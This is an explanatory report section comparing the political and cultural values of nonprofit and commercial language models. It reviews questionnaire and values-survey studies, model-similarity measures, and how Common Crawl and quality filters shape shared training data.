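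Repeating the questions helps researchers tell a moderate model from one that is guessing, because only the moderate model will give much the same answers each time. Researchers can also include the opposite of each statement. A model that agrees with everything will then average zero, but they can identify it because it agrees with both "taxes are too high" and "taxes are too low". An average is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how consistent the answers were.

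### GPT-J, Pythia and Olmo

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested 14 models, including EleutherAI's community-built GPT-J and corporate models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models fell in all four quarters of the political compass. The clearest pattern was that BERT, an early Google model, and its variants gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because the older models learned partly from books, while later ones learned mostly from the web, though they note that training on human feedback may also have played a part. The corporate models differed a good deal among themselves, and one EleutherAI model is too few to show what volunteer projects have in common.

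To test the effect of text more directly, they trained two corporate models further on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved Meta's RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, which is a shift from conservative to liberal. Most other shifts were small. News articles, for example, changed RoBERTa's social score by only 0.64 on average. These models are now very old, but the experiment showed that training text can change a model's political answers while its developer and design stay the same.

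*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* offers much better evidence on nonprofit models. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at several stages of training, along with EleutherAI's Pythia 12B and Falcon2 11B, from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi. They used 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. Each statement appeared in 72 versions, which combined different wordings and instructions, and each model answered every version 30 times in English. The researchers then scored the models on eight policy issues from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

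Olmo 3's answers favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. They opposed free-market economics and strict limits on migration. The answers leaned the same way from the base model to the finished assistant. Falcon2's answers were similar, and earlier studies have found that large commercial models also lean left. These results don't suggest that Ai2's nonprofit status gave Olmo unusual politics, although the study included no comparable commercial model.

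Pythia looked different, with answers that slightly favoured restricting migration and no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues. But it also gave many invalid answers, and it is a 2023 base model not trained to follow instructions, so its apparent moderation probably reflects limited ability.

The researchers also measured the politics of the training text. They had one set of language models label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Another model then judged whether the political documents supported or opposed each policy. For each issue, the text's score was:

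*S = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)*

The last column of the table shows how closely these scores matched the model's own stances across the eight issues, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and stage | Training text | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | General pretraining text | 1.77 | 0.92 |
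| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining text | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3 after example answers | Example answers | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| Falcon2 base | Filtered web text | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia base | The Pile | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |

Each of these correlations rests on only eight issues. The pretraining collections also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If two collections correlate at that level, a model whose stances correlate at 0.92 with one must correlate at 0.77 or more with the other. Olmo's answers would therefore fit EleutherAI's Pile fairly well, even though Ai2 didn't use it. Olmo's match with its own training text is what we'd expect if models absorb opinions from that text, but it can't show that Ai2's particular choices gave Olmo its stances.

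The similarity between collections may matter more for governance. EleutherAI, Ai2 and the Abu Dhabi institute chose their text separately, and the researchers picked these models because their sources didn't overlap. Yet all the collections leaned the same way on every issue, though some leaned more strongly than others, for instance on free-market economics. This supports the sceptics' expectation that separate developers will end up with similar opinions in their data, and suggests that this can happen without developers copying one another.

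Olmo's example answers contained a smaller share of political material than its pretraining text, but that material leaned much further left. On five of the eight issues, its stance was significantly stronger. Because the example answers leaned the same way as the pretraining text, we wouldn't expect them to reverse Olmo's politics. This is consistent with the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, in which the choice of example answers changed models' stances considerably. A community that wanted a conservative Olmo would learn more by replacing the example answers with ones that leaned right.

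The figures for left and right also depend on how the text was labelled. The labelling instructions used American cues, such as "death tax" for the right and "estate tax" for the left. In a check on news articles, the labelling models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the left's share of the training text could be larger than the table shows.

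### Country and language

There is stronger evidence that a model's politics depend on where its developer is based and which language people use. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from Edward Snowden to Hong Kong opposition politicians, rather than answer a questionnaire. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positively its writer seemed to view the person. They tested each model in up to six languages and had 257,417 usable ratings after removing refusals and descriptions of the wrong person.

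To interpret the ratings, the researchers tagged each rated person with political themes such as equality or nationalisation. The largest pattern accounted for 54.7% of the variation in average ratings by theme, and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. The developer's region had a separate effect. Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Russian models did so for people who supported Russia or traditional morality.

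The effects of language and region usually added to each other. American models answering in English rated Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese. Buyl and colleagues didn't calculate whether language or region mattered more. Despite their paper's title, they also didn't try to identify the causes, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models.

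Models from companies in the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini rated people with progressive causes more highly, and xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, while Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's model had a more international outlook than Baidu's. These models date from 2024, and newer versions may compare differently. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). He thinks they could still matter because so many people will use these systems.

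Buyl and colleagues didn't compare types of organisation, but they did test Teuken 7B, which the German research consortium OpenGPT-X built specifically to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. When prompted in French and Spanish, Teuken was a clear outlier at the progressive end. This public-interest project may have succeeded in giving its model a distinctive outlook, but the result may also come from the way Teuken used the rating scale. Teuken often answered "very negative", and it was one of the smallest models in the study and invented a surname for the footballer Romelu Lukaku. If the rating scale explains its position, the model's weakness made it look distinctive instead of moderate.

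Country and language measurably affect a model's political positions, but the effect of being a nonprofit is still unknown and hard to separate from them. If Apertus had unusual politics, the reason could be its public funding, its Swiss developers or its large share of non-English training text.

### A fair comparison

None of these four main studies (by Feng, Röttger, Buyl and their colleagues, and the one on Olmo's training text) tested BLOOM or Apertus, or matched noncommercial models with similar commercial ones. They therefore can't settle whether broad participation or public control changes a model's politics.

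A fair test would start by choosing the models before anyone saw the results. Stoltz and colleagues warn that researchers often compare models against convenient rivals and test those rivals under poor conditions. They cite a re-examination of seven papers that claimed large gains from reinforcement learning, where the gains disappeared because the papers had understated how well the original models performed. In a political comparison, a prompt that suited one model could similarly make another look confused or neutral.

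Researchers would need to match each noncommercial model with a commercial one of similar size, release date and language mix, and compare base models with base models and assistants with assistants. Olmo 3 32B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B seem well matched, but Ai2 used answers from Qwen to train Olmo's Think version, so any similarity in their political answers might simply result from that training. Also comparing Olmo with a model from another company, such as one of Google's Gemma models, would help to check this. To separate the effect of governance from that of nationality, the study would also need models from companies and nonprofits in the same countries.

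The questions should cover issues that divide reasonable people, in every language that both models handle well. Researchers would ask each question many times, with different wordings, reversed statements and shuffled options, and without hinting at the user's politics. They would also collect open-ended answers and ask judges who don't know who made the model to rate them. Along with each model's average position, they would report how often it gave a usable answer, contradicted itself and presented more than one side.

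The number of developers tested matters more than the number of answers collected. The study of Olmo collected about 516,000 answers from each model it tested, which is plenty for describing that model. But Olmo comes from a single nonprofit, so its answers can't show what nonprofits have in common. Testing ten commercial and ten noncommercial developers would be far more informative, though it might be hard to find ten noncommercial ones with comparable models.

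Researchers would then compare the gap between the two groups with the spread inside each. For example, suppose the companies' models scored between −0.6 and −0.2 on some issue, the noncommercial ones scored between −0.5 and −0.3, and rewording moved a typical score by 0.1. The two groups would have about the same average, and the noncommercial models would add no position that people couldn't already find in a commercial chatbot. If one noncommercial model consistently scored 0.4, it would widen the range of positions available, even if the other nine were no different from the companies' models.

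## Do their models hold different cultural and moral values?

None of the main political studies tested BLOOM, although its makers tried harder than most to include many languages and cultures. In other researchers' tests on cultural and moral questions, its answers matched views common in rich Western democracies less closely than several commercial models' answers did. It's hard to tell whether this reflects an unusual outlook or a poor ability to follow the questions.

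### From a survey question to a distance

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has asked people in nearly 100 countries about subjects such as trust, religion, migration and ethics. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), the survey's seventh wave covered 66 countries, had 259 core questions and used random samples that represent each country's adults.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) turned survey questions into prompts, such as whether most people can be trusted or you need to be very careful in dealing with people. Each prompt contained the question, its answer options and the start of a sentence for the model to complete with its choice. They repeated each prompt as many times as a country had respondents, to get a spread of answers they could compare with that country's.

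For the comparison they used the Jensen–Shannon measure, which in its usual form is:

*distance = ½ Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>i</sub> / m<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ q<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(q<sub>i</sub> / m<sub>i</sub>)*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the model's answers that choose option *i*, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the country's people who choose it, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the average of the two. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a model says in 80% of runs that most people can be trusted. Its distance is about 0.01 from a country where 70% of people agree, and about 0.19 from a country where 30% do. The average distance over all the questions shows which countries the model resembles most.

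*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the share of people who take the affirmative side on each topic. This makes the results easier to read but loses the difference between strong and mild agreement.

### BLOOM compared with four commercial models

Zhou and colleagues tested BLOOM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen to see how closely each fits countries that are WEIRD, psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. For each model, they ranked the countries by similarity to its answers, then compared that ranking with rankings of the same countries by schooling, income and other measures. In the first five rows of the table, 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

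| | BLOOM | Qwen | Llama 3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Educated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Industrialised | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Rich | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Democratic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Answers judged to violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 15.6% | 14.0% | 14.7% | 11.9% | 13.9% |

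BLOOM has the lowest or joint-lowest figure in four of the first five rows. It still fits WEIRD countries better than others, but this tendency is weaker than in GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to BLOOM's training on text in 46 languages. If they are right, participation changed the model's values, because volunteers helped choose those languages and many of the sources. But the study didn't compare BLOOM with a similar model trained on different languages, so their explanation is untested.

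A large company built Qwen, but the model is almost as far from the Western pattern as BigScience's BLOOM. This makes it harder to attribute BLOOM's result to BigScience's governance. Both developers trained on a good deal of text from outside the English-speaking world, which seems a more likely cause than who was in charge.

The last row of the table comes from a separate test. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM to check whether each survey answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration, and counted a violation when at least two of the three flagged one. BLOOM's answers had the most violations. They included agreement that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and a rating of stealing property as somewhat justifiable. Llama 3 also gave the first answer, and Qwen the second.

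Zhou and colleagues conclude from results like these that models with more cultural variety are also more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-3.5 fits Western countries best, yet its violation rate nearly matches Qwen's. The researchers also applied human-rights charters from Asia, the Arab region and Africa, and BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 under all three.

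The judging was also too inaccurate to settle such small differences. When two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert deciding the disputed ones, they found that the model judges were wrong about 9% of the time. The gap between the best and worst models is only 3.7 percentage points. Some of the answers counted as violations were also factual claims rather than moral opinions. For example, BLOOM and GPT-4 were each marked down for answering that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections.

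### Distinct values or a weak model?

Guessing can make a model look culturally balanced, just as it can make one look politically moderate. In the example about trust, a model that picks each option half the time is about 0.03 from both the trusting country and the wary one, while the model with a clear opinion is 0.10 from them on average. If BLOOM guessed on some questions, its answers could seem less Western for a reason unrelated to its training text.

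Zhou and colleagues don't say which version of BLOOM they used. This matters because BLOOM comes in several sizes, and only BLOOMZ had extra training in following instructions. They also used a single prompt, so their results don't show how much BLOOM's answers would change with different wording.

A small Latin American study shows how misleading a weak model's answers can be. In *Advancing Equitable AI*, Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025) put 54 questions about the region from Reddit forums to six models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, and compared the answers with those of 12 Latin Americans, nine of them men. BLOOM gave no answer to nine of the questions. Its answers averaged 476 words, while the people's averaged between 27 and 45. Some of BLOOM's answers just repeated a sentence. When asked about a claim that the United States had joined Latin America, it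 repeatedly wrote that it was happy about this.

Yet BLOOM's answers matched the Latin Americans' best in tone, which a program rated from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The Latin Americans wrote critically about subjects such as corruption and colonisation, and their two sets of answers had medians of −0.85 and −0.96. BLOOM's median was −0.99, while ChatGPT's was almost 1. BLOOM was the only model whose tone didn't differ significantly from the people's. Judged on tone alone, it would have seemed to represent Latin American opinion best, but its answers were the least similar to theirs in meaning. It also came last on the researchers' combined score for cultural expressiveness, with 0.45 against 0.62 for Zephyr, the best unmodified model.

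Stronger models have a related problem. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite, so their scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. The models' scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.81, so models that tended to agree with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Much of what a survey measures in models may therefore be a tendency to agree.

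BLOOM's results probably reflect both its training text and its weakness at answering survey questions. Qwen, which was trained to follow instructions, came out nearly as un-Western, so a model can get a result like BLOOM's without guessing. But the looping answers in the Latin American study are a good reason not to take BLOOM's survey answers at face value. Repeating Zhou and colleagues' test with BLOOMZ, and with reversed versions of the statements, would help separate the two explanations.

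### What larger comparisons show about commercial models

Several larger studies cover only commercial models, so they can't show whether nonprofit models hold different values, but they do provide a baseline for comparison.

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked five American and five Chinese models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. They used Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores national cultures on dimensions such as individualism. The models gave every country much the same moderate profile, although real countries differ widely on these dimensions.

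The models seemed to fit countries such as India well only because those countries are close to the global average. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country, so that a high score means the models captured something distinctive about it. The United States scored 1.99, Germany came next with 1.13, and China scored 0.87. Chinese models also fitted the United States better than China. These results suggest that mainstream models share a default outlook, and that asking them for another country's perspective does little to shift it, at least for models of that generation.

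GYROval is a newer and more careful test. It uses two scales from the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists developed from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to emancipation, which covers autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice. Each of the test's 225 items describes a situation and offers two legitimate courses of action. A model's score is the share of times it picks the secular or emancipative one. One item is an accidental duplicate, so 224 are distinct. Twenty models answered the items in English, and 11 of them also answered in Russian.

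Didenko and colleagues found that the models' ranking was fairly stable even though their scores varied. On average, models picked the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. Switching to Russian moved scores by only about 3 percentage points on average and mostly preserved the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places between roles. If a nonprofit's model took this test, its rank would be informative about its values only near the top or bottom.

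The researchers point out several limits. No people took the test, so it can't show which country a model resembles. They used one prompt wording and always listed the options in the same order. In 129 of the 141 items where they could identify the secular or emancipative option automatically, it came second, so a model that tends to pick the second option regardless of content would look more liberal than it is.

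Counting products can overstate pluralism. Two products from the Russian company Yandex, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers to all 214 items that both could answer, so the panel's 20 names represented at most 19 different models.

None of the 20 models came from a nonprofit or a community project. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) also leaves out such models. It puts 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Didenko and colleagues have published their test items, so the developers of Olmo or Apertus could run the test fairly cheaply.

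### Similar wording and shared mistakes

Other researchers compare models' answers directly instead of using surveys. *Artificial Hivemind* covers more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. Each model received 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. A program then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that answers could be scored for similarity, with identical answers scoring 1. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81.

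Those figures are less striking than they look, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when two answers to the same request had different ideas, half of the pairs scored above about 0.7. But the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

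All 15 of those models came from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, and *Artificial Hivemind* mainly compares individual models and model families rather than kinds of developer. So neither study shows whether noncommercial models differ from commercial ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The measure excludes agreement on correct answers, but even independent models would agree more often than that because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

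The study found more agreement between models that share a developer or a base architecture. Accurate models also agreed more with one another, so models seem to converge in their mistakes as they improve. This makes it hard to interpret a difference between a nonprofit's model and the leading commercial ones. A weak model may differ because it makes cruder mistakes, and become more like the others as it improves.

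Neither measure tests values. Two people who both compare time to a river, or who make the same arithmetic mistake, may still disagree about divorce. Similarity scores can also miss disagreements. A program could rate "divorce is always justifiable" and "divorce is never justifiable" as close because they have the same topic and nearly the same words. Shared phrases and mistakes do suggest that developers have used similar text or methods, which could also give their models similar values.

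### Nearness, variety and acceptability

Closeness to many cultures, diversity and moral soundness are separate qualities, and a model can have one without the others. Writers on this subject often treat the first as if it implied the other two.

Nearness is how closely a model's answers resemble those of a particular population, and variety is how much its answers differ from one another or from other models' answers. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) treats cultural alignment and diversity as goals that can conflict. Suppose 90% of a country's people hold one view. A model that matches the country will give the minority's view only one time in ten, and if every developer matches the same country, switching chatbots won't help the minority. Even if the country is evenly divided, a model that matches it gives each person only one of the two views unless it sets out both sides.

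An answer is acceptable if it is morally defensible, and a model that matches a population's opinions more closely can give less acceptable answers. GPT-3.5 answered the survey's question about a man beating his wife with "never justified", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model closer to Tajik opinion on this question would be worse by most moral standards, including those of many people in Tajikistan.

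Some tests of moral judgement help separate unacceptable answers from merely different ones. Didenko and colleagues describe MoralChoice, which has 687 scenarios where people largely agree on the right action and 680 where they don't. A model that gives unusual answers to the first set is probably making moral mistakes, while unusual answers to the second could add a reasonable viewpoint that other models leave out. Zhou and colleagues' human-rights test mixes the two kinds of question. It includes items on agreement with plainly sexist statements and an item on whether someone would want a drug addict as a neighbour, on which the researchers themselves disagreed.

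Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could build human-rights principles into a model's training, though they expect this to only partly resolve the tension. A community that wanted its model to reflect local opinion would still have to decide which local opinions the principles should override.

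## Common Crawl and quality filters: how far the training data are shared

Most developers who publish their sources take much of their text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They then filter these pages with programs, several of which were trained on the same few sets of examples. This shared material may be one reason noncommercial models give familiar answers to political questions.

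### Who runs the archive

Common Crawl is a nonprofit organisation that has copied public web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, because he feared that Google's store of data would make the company a "monopoly of innovation". He still chairs the board, and his family's foundation supplies most of the money. Common Crawl had one employee when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. It now reports a staff of about 18 and an archive of more than 10 petabytes, to which it adds a crawl of around two billion pages roughly once a month.

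Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. He notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI run their own crawlers, while almost all other developers who describe their training data rely on Common Crawl. The Mozilla Foundation found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of it.

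Common Crawl, a nonprofit, already controls much of the raw data used to train chatbots, including commercial ones, but this hasn't given the public much say. Baack recommended that it set up formal ways for people to request changes to the crawl. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has invited speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites, which is a small step in that direction.

### How it chooses pages and what it misses

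Common Crawl ranks websites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone could reach a site by following links from other sites. In its usual form, the score of a site *x* is:

*C(x) = 1/d(y<sub>1</sub>, x) + 1/d(y<sub>2</sub>, x) + …*

Here *d(y, x)* is the smallest number of links that lead from site *y* to site *x*. A site that links directly to *x* adds 1 to the score, and a site two links away adds ½. The crawler is more likely to include sites with high scores, and it copies more of their pages. It also favours addresses it hasn't visited for a while, but about half the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one.

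The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would bring in more "junk". Much of that would be spam, but pages with few links also include the websites of small communities, so Baack thinks the ranking puts these sites at a disadvantage.

Common Crawl's archive holds only a sample of pages from each site and hardly any PDFs, and its staff reject the common claim that it is a copy of the internet. Facebook and some other large social networks have long blocked the crawler. Most of the text is in English, partly because the crawler runs on American computers and multilingual sites often send it their English version. An early study, *What's in the Box?* (2021), concluded that the archive over-represents younger English speakers in developed countries.

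Common Crawl leaves hate speech and pornography in its archive because someone might want to study them. Developers who don't want this material have to remove it themselves, so they make most of the decisions about content.

### Publishers who want to leave

News publishers increasingly refuse to let Common Crawl copy their pages. In November 2025, The Atlantic reported that the archive contained millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge readers. According to excerpts in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, Common Crawl's search page showed no New York Times articles for many crawls that contained them. Common Crawl denied lying to publishers and said it doesn't log in to websites or get around paywalls.

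Common Crawl (2025) published a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received. According to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, the list includes the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times and a single entry covering more than 900 news sites. She reports that in June 2026 Digital Content Next, an American trade body, demanded that Common Crawl stop copying its members' protected articles and delete those it already had. The trade body's lawyer argued that copyright holders shouldn't have to opt out.

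OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic then promised on 30 October 2026 to recognise a single instruction that websites can use to refuse AI training. The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* explains that the instruction will cover only future training, and that companies may still use a site's text unless the owner changes the setting. The instruction also can't apply to copies on other people's sites. Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* reports that publishers suing Google allege that pirated copies of their works got into Common Crawl from such sites.

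These disputes could change the mix of opinion in the archive without any developer intending it. If established newspapers leave while campaign groups and partisan blogs stay, the remaining text will cover politics differently. A 2025 study found that respecting opt-outs barely reduced models' general knowledge. That result is encouraging for Apertus, which its developers present as legally compliant, and EPFL lists the study among the project's related publications. But a model's general knowledge can stay the same even when its training data contain a narrower range of opinion.

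### What happens to a page

Dolma 3, Ai2's pretraining collection for Olmo 3, shows how developers turn Common Crawl into training text. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 crawls and report how many documents remained after each step.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Copy pages from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Apply simple rules and keep only English | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
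| Remove near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Remove repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Suppose that one of these pages is a Nigerian pastor's blog post about marriage. A program first strips out the menus and formatting. Simple rules then reject the post if its web address is on a block list, or if it is too short, repeats itself or contains too many symbols. Another program identifies the language. If the pastor quotes long passages in Yoruba, this program might not recognise the post as English, and the post would be discarded.

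The next steps remove duplicates. If 40 churches had reposted the text word for word, Ai2 would keep one copy. This saves computing time but also removes a sign of how many people thought the post worth repeating. Fewer than 4% of the original documents remain at this point, although most of the text that deduplication removes still exists elsewhere in the collection.

Ai2 then sorts the surviving pages into 24 topics and scores them for quality. It ranks each page only against others on the same topic, so the pastor's post isn't compared with physics lectures. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of a topic's text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

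To decide how much of each topic to use, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures and tested them on standard tasks. It used the results to predict which mixture would give the best average score, and that mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. Politics was one of the 24 topics, so this procedure also determined how much political writing went into Olmo's training data. The best mixture changed when Ai2 used different tests, so tests written by a community could change it too.

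### How a program learns what good writing is

A learned quality filter starts from two piles of text. One contains examples that the developer considers good, and the other usually contains ordinary web pages. A classifier then learns to tell them apart. FastText, the classifier that Ai2 used, is simple enough to score billions of pages cheaply. Roughly speaking, it learns a weight for each word, which is positive if the word is more typical of the good pile and negative if it is more typical of the other. A page of *n* words then gets this score:

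*z = (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>) / n*

*score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)*

The score is 0.73 if the average weight is 1, and 0.27 if it is −1. The developer then sets a threshold and discards pages that score below it. The classifier measures only whether a page uses words similar to those in the good examples, not whether its argument is sound.

The quality filter for DCLM, a public web collection, uses simple explanations from Reddit and instructions with answers as its examples of good text. DCLM's main version keeps the top 10% of pages, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). For Dolma 3, Ai2 added two sets of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, to the good examples. WildChat contains replies from OpenAI's models, so Ai2 selected Olmo's web text partly for its resemblance to a commercial chatbot's replies. Commercial models can therefore influence a nonprofit's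 base model before post-training begins by affecting which human-written pages it is trained on, though they don't change the text of those pages.

FineWeb-Edu relies more directly on a model's judgement. It is a subset of FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face made from Common Crawl. *GneissWeb* (2025) explains that Meta's Llama 3 70B graded pages for educational value, and that a smaller classifier learned to imitate the grades. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a scale from 0 to 5, with higher scores for academic topics and polished writing. Keeping pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, or 36%.

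A governing body would have to change the two filters in different ways. With FineWeb-Edu, members could debate and revise the written definition of quality, perhaps to ask for pages that explain a way of life to outsiders. Llama would still apply the definition, and might apply it badly to cultures poorly covered in its training data. DCLM has no such definition, so members would have to choose different training examples and see which pages the filter then kept.

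In experiments on multilingual filtering, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that changing the classifier's examples affected performance more than the randomness of training the language model did. The researchers think the examples strongly influence which areas of knowledge survive filtering. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filters improve models by removing bad pages, not because the pages they keep resemble the good examples. Its classifiers also learned irrelevant features, such as a text's length. So a filter may accidentally exclude a group's writing because, for example, the group tends to write short posts.

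### How much text developers share

The Pile, which EleutherAI used to train Pythia, combined 22 sources, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025). One was a filtered part of Common Crawl. EleutherAI built the filter using pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times as examples of good text. Some companies have also described their training data, including Meta for its first Llama model and OpenAI for GPT-3. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) summarises GPT-3's data mix.

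| Training data | Common Crawl's part | Filter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (EleutherAI) | One of 22 sources | Classifier trained on pages popular on Reddit | Baack; Kandpal and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 (Ai2) | The majority | Classifier trained on Reddit explanations, instructions with answers, and chatbot conversations | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection built from Common Crawl | A high-quality selection, FineWeb-2-HQ | EPFL |
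| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 60% of the training mix | Reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes | *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) and Llama 2 (Meta) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Baack |

Baack gives a higher figure for GPT-3, with over 80% of its tokens coming from Common Crawl. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI repeated its smaller sources more often, which reduced Common Crawl's share of the text used in training.

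The noncommercial and decentralized projects share an archive, Common Crawl. BigScience took 38% of its text from a Common Crawl extract. Covenant AI used DCLM, and Nous used FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for Consilience, all of which are filtered from Common Crawl. How much these projects share with today's commercial models is unknown, because leading companies increasingly don't describe their data. The companies' crawlers probably visit many of the same websites, but outsiders can't check how much of that text the companies use.

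Developers who use the same archive can still train on mostly different pages. If two developers each independently kept a random 10% of the archive, only about a tenth of the pages in each collection would appear in the other, whereas identical filters would leave them with the same pages. As developers copy more of one another's filters, their training text overlaps more.

The political leanings found in the training text for Olmo, Pythia and Falcon2 were very similar. The developers built their collections separately, but all three drew on Common Crawl, so the similarity may come partly from the archive. This makes it weaker evidence that developers would arrive at the same mix of opinions without a shared source.

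### Whose writing the filters remove

A filter can shrink a group's share of the text without aiming at the group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pages come from group A and 100 from group B. If the filter keeps 40% of A's pages and 20% of B's, 360 and 20 remain, and B's share falls from 10% to 5.3%:

*20 / (360 + 20) = 0.053*

Repeating the highest-scoring pages can reduce B's share further. If the top 50 all come from A and the developer uses each one seven times, the collection grows to 680 pages and B's share drops to 2.9%.

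These shares don't measure how many opinions were lost. If most of B's lost pages were advertisements, the filter may have removed few opinions. But the 20 remaining pages are the ones most similar in style to the good examples. If people in group B who write like textbook authors also tend to think like them, the remaining pages will misrepresent the rest of the group.

Learned filters can exclude some groups' writing, as the block list did when it removed text in African American English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, tended to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. In 2024, Lucy and colleagues' *AboutMe* showed that quality filters often systematically exclude particular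 communities and subjects. These results may not apply to newer filters, which use different examples, but FineWeb-Edu's preference for polished academic writing gives good reason to expect similar exclusions.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is often scarce and misrepresented in open training datasets. A model trained on these datasets could learn a stereotype of the dialect instead of how its speakers write.

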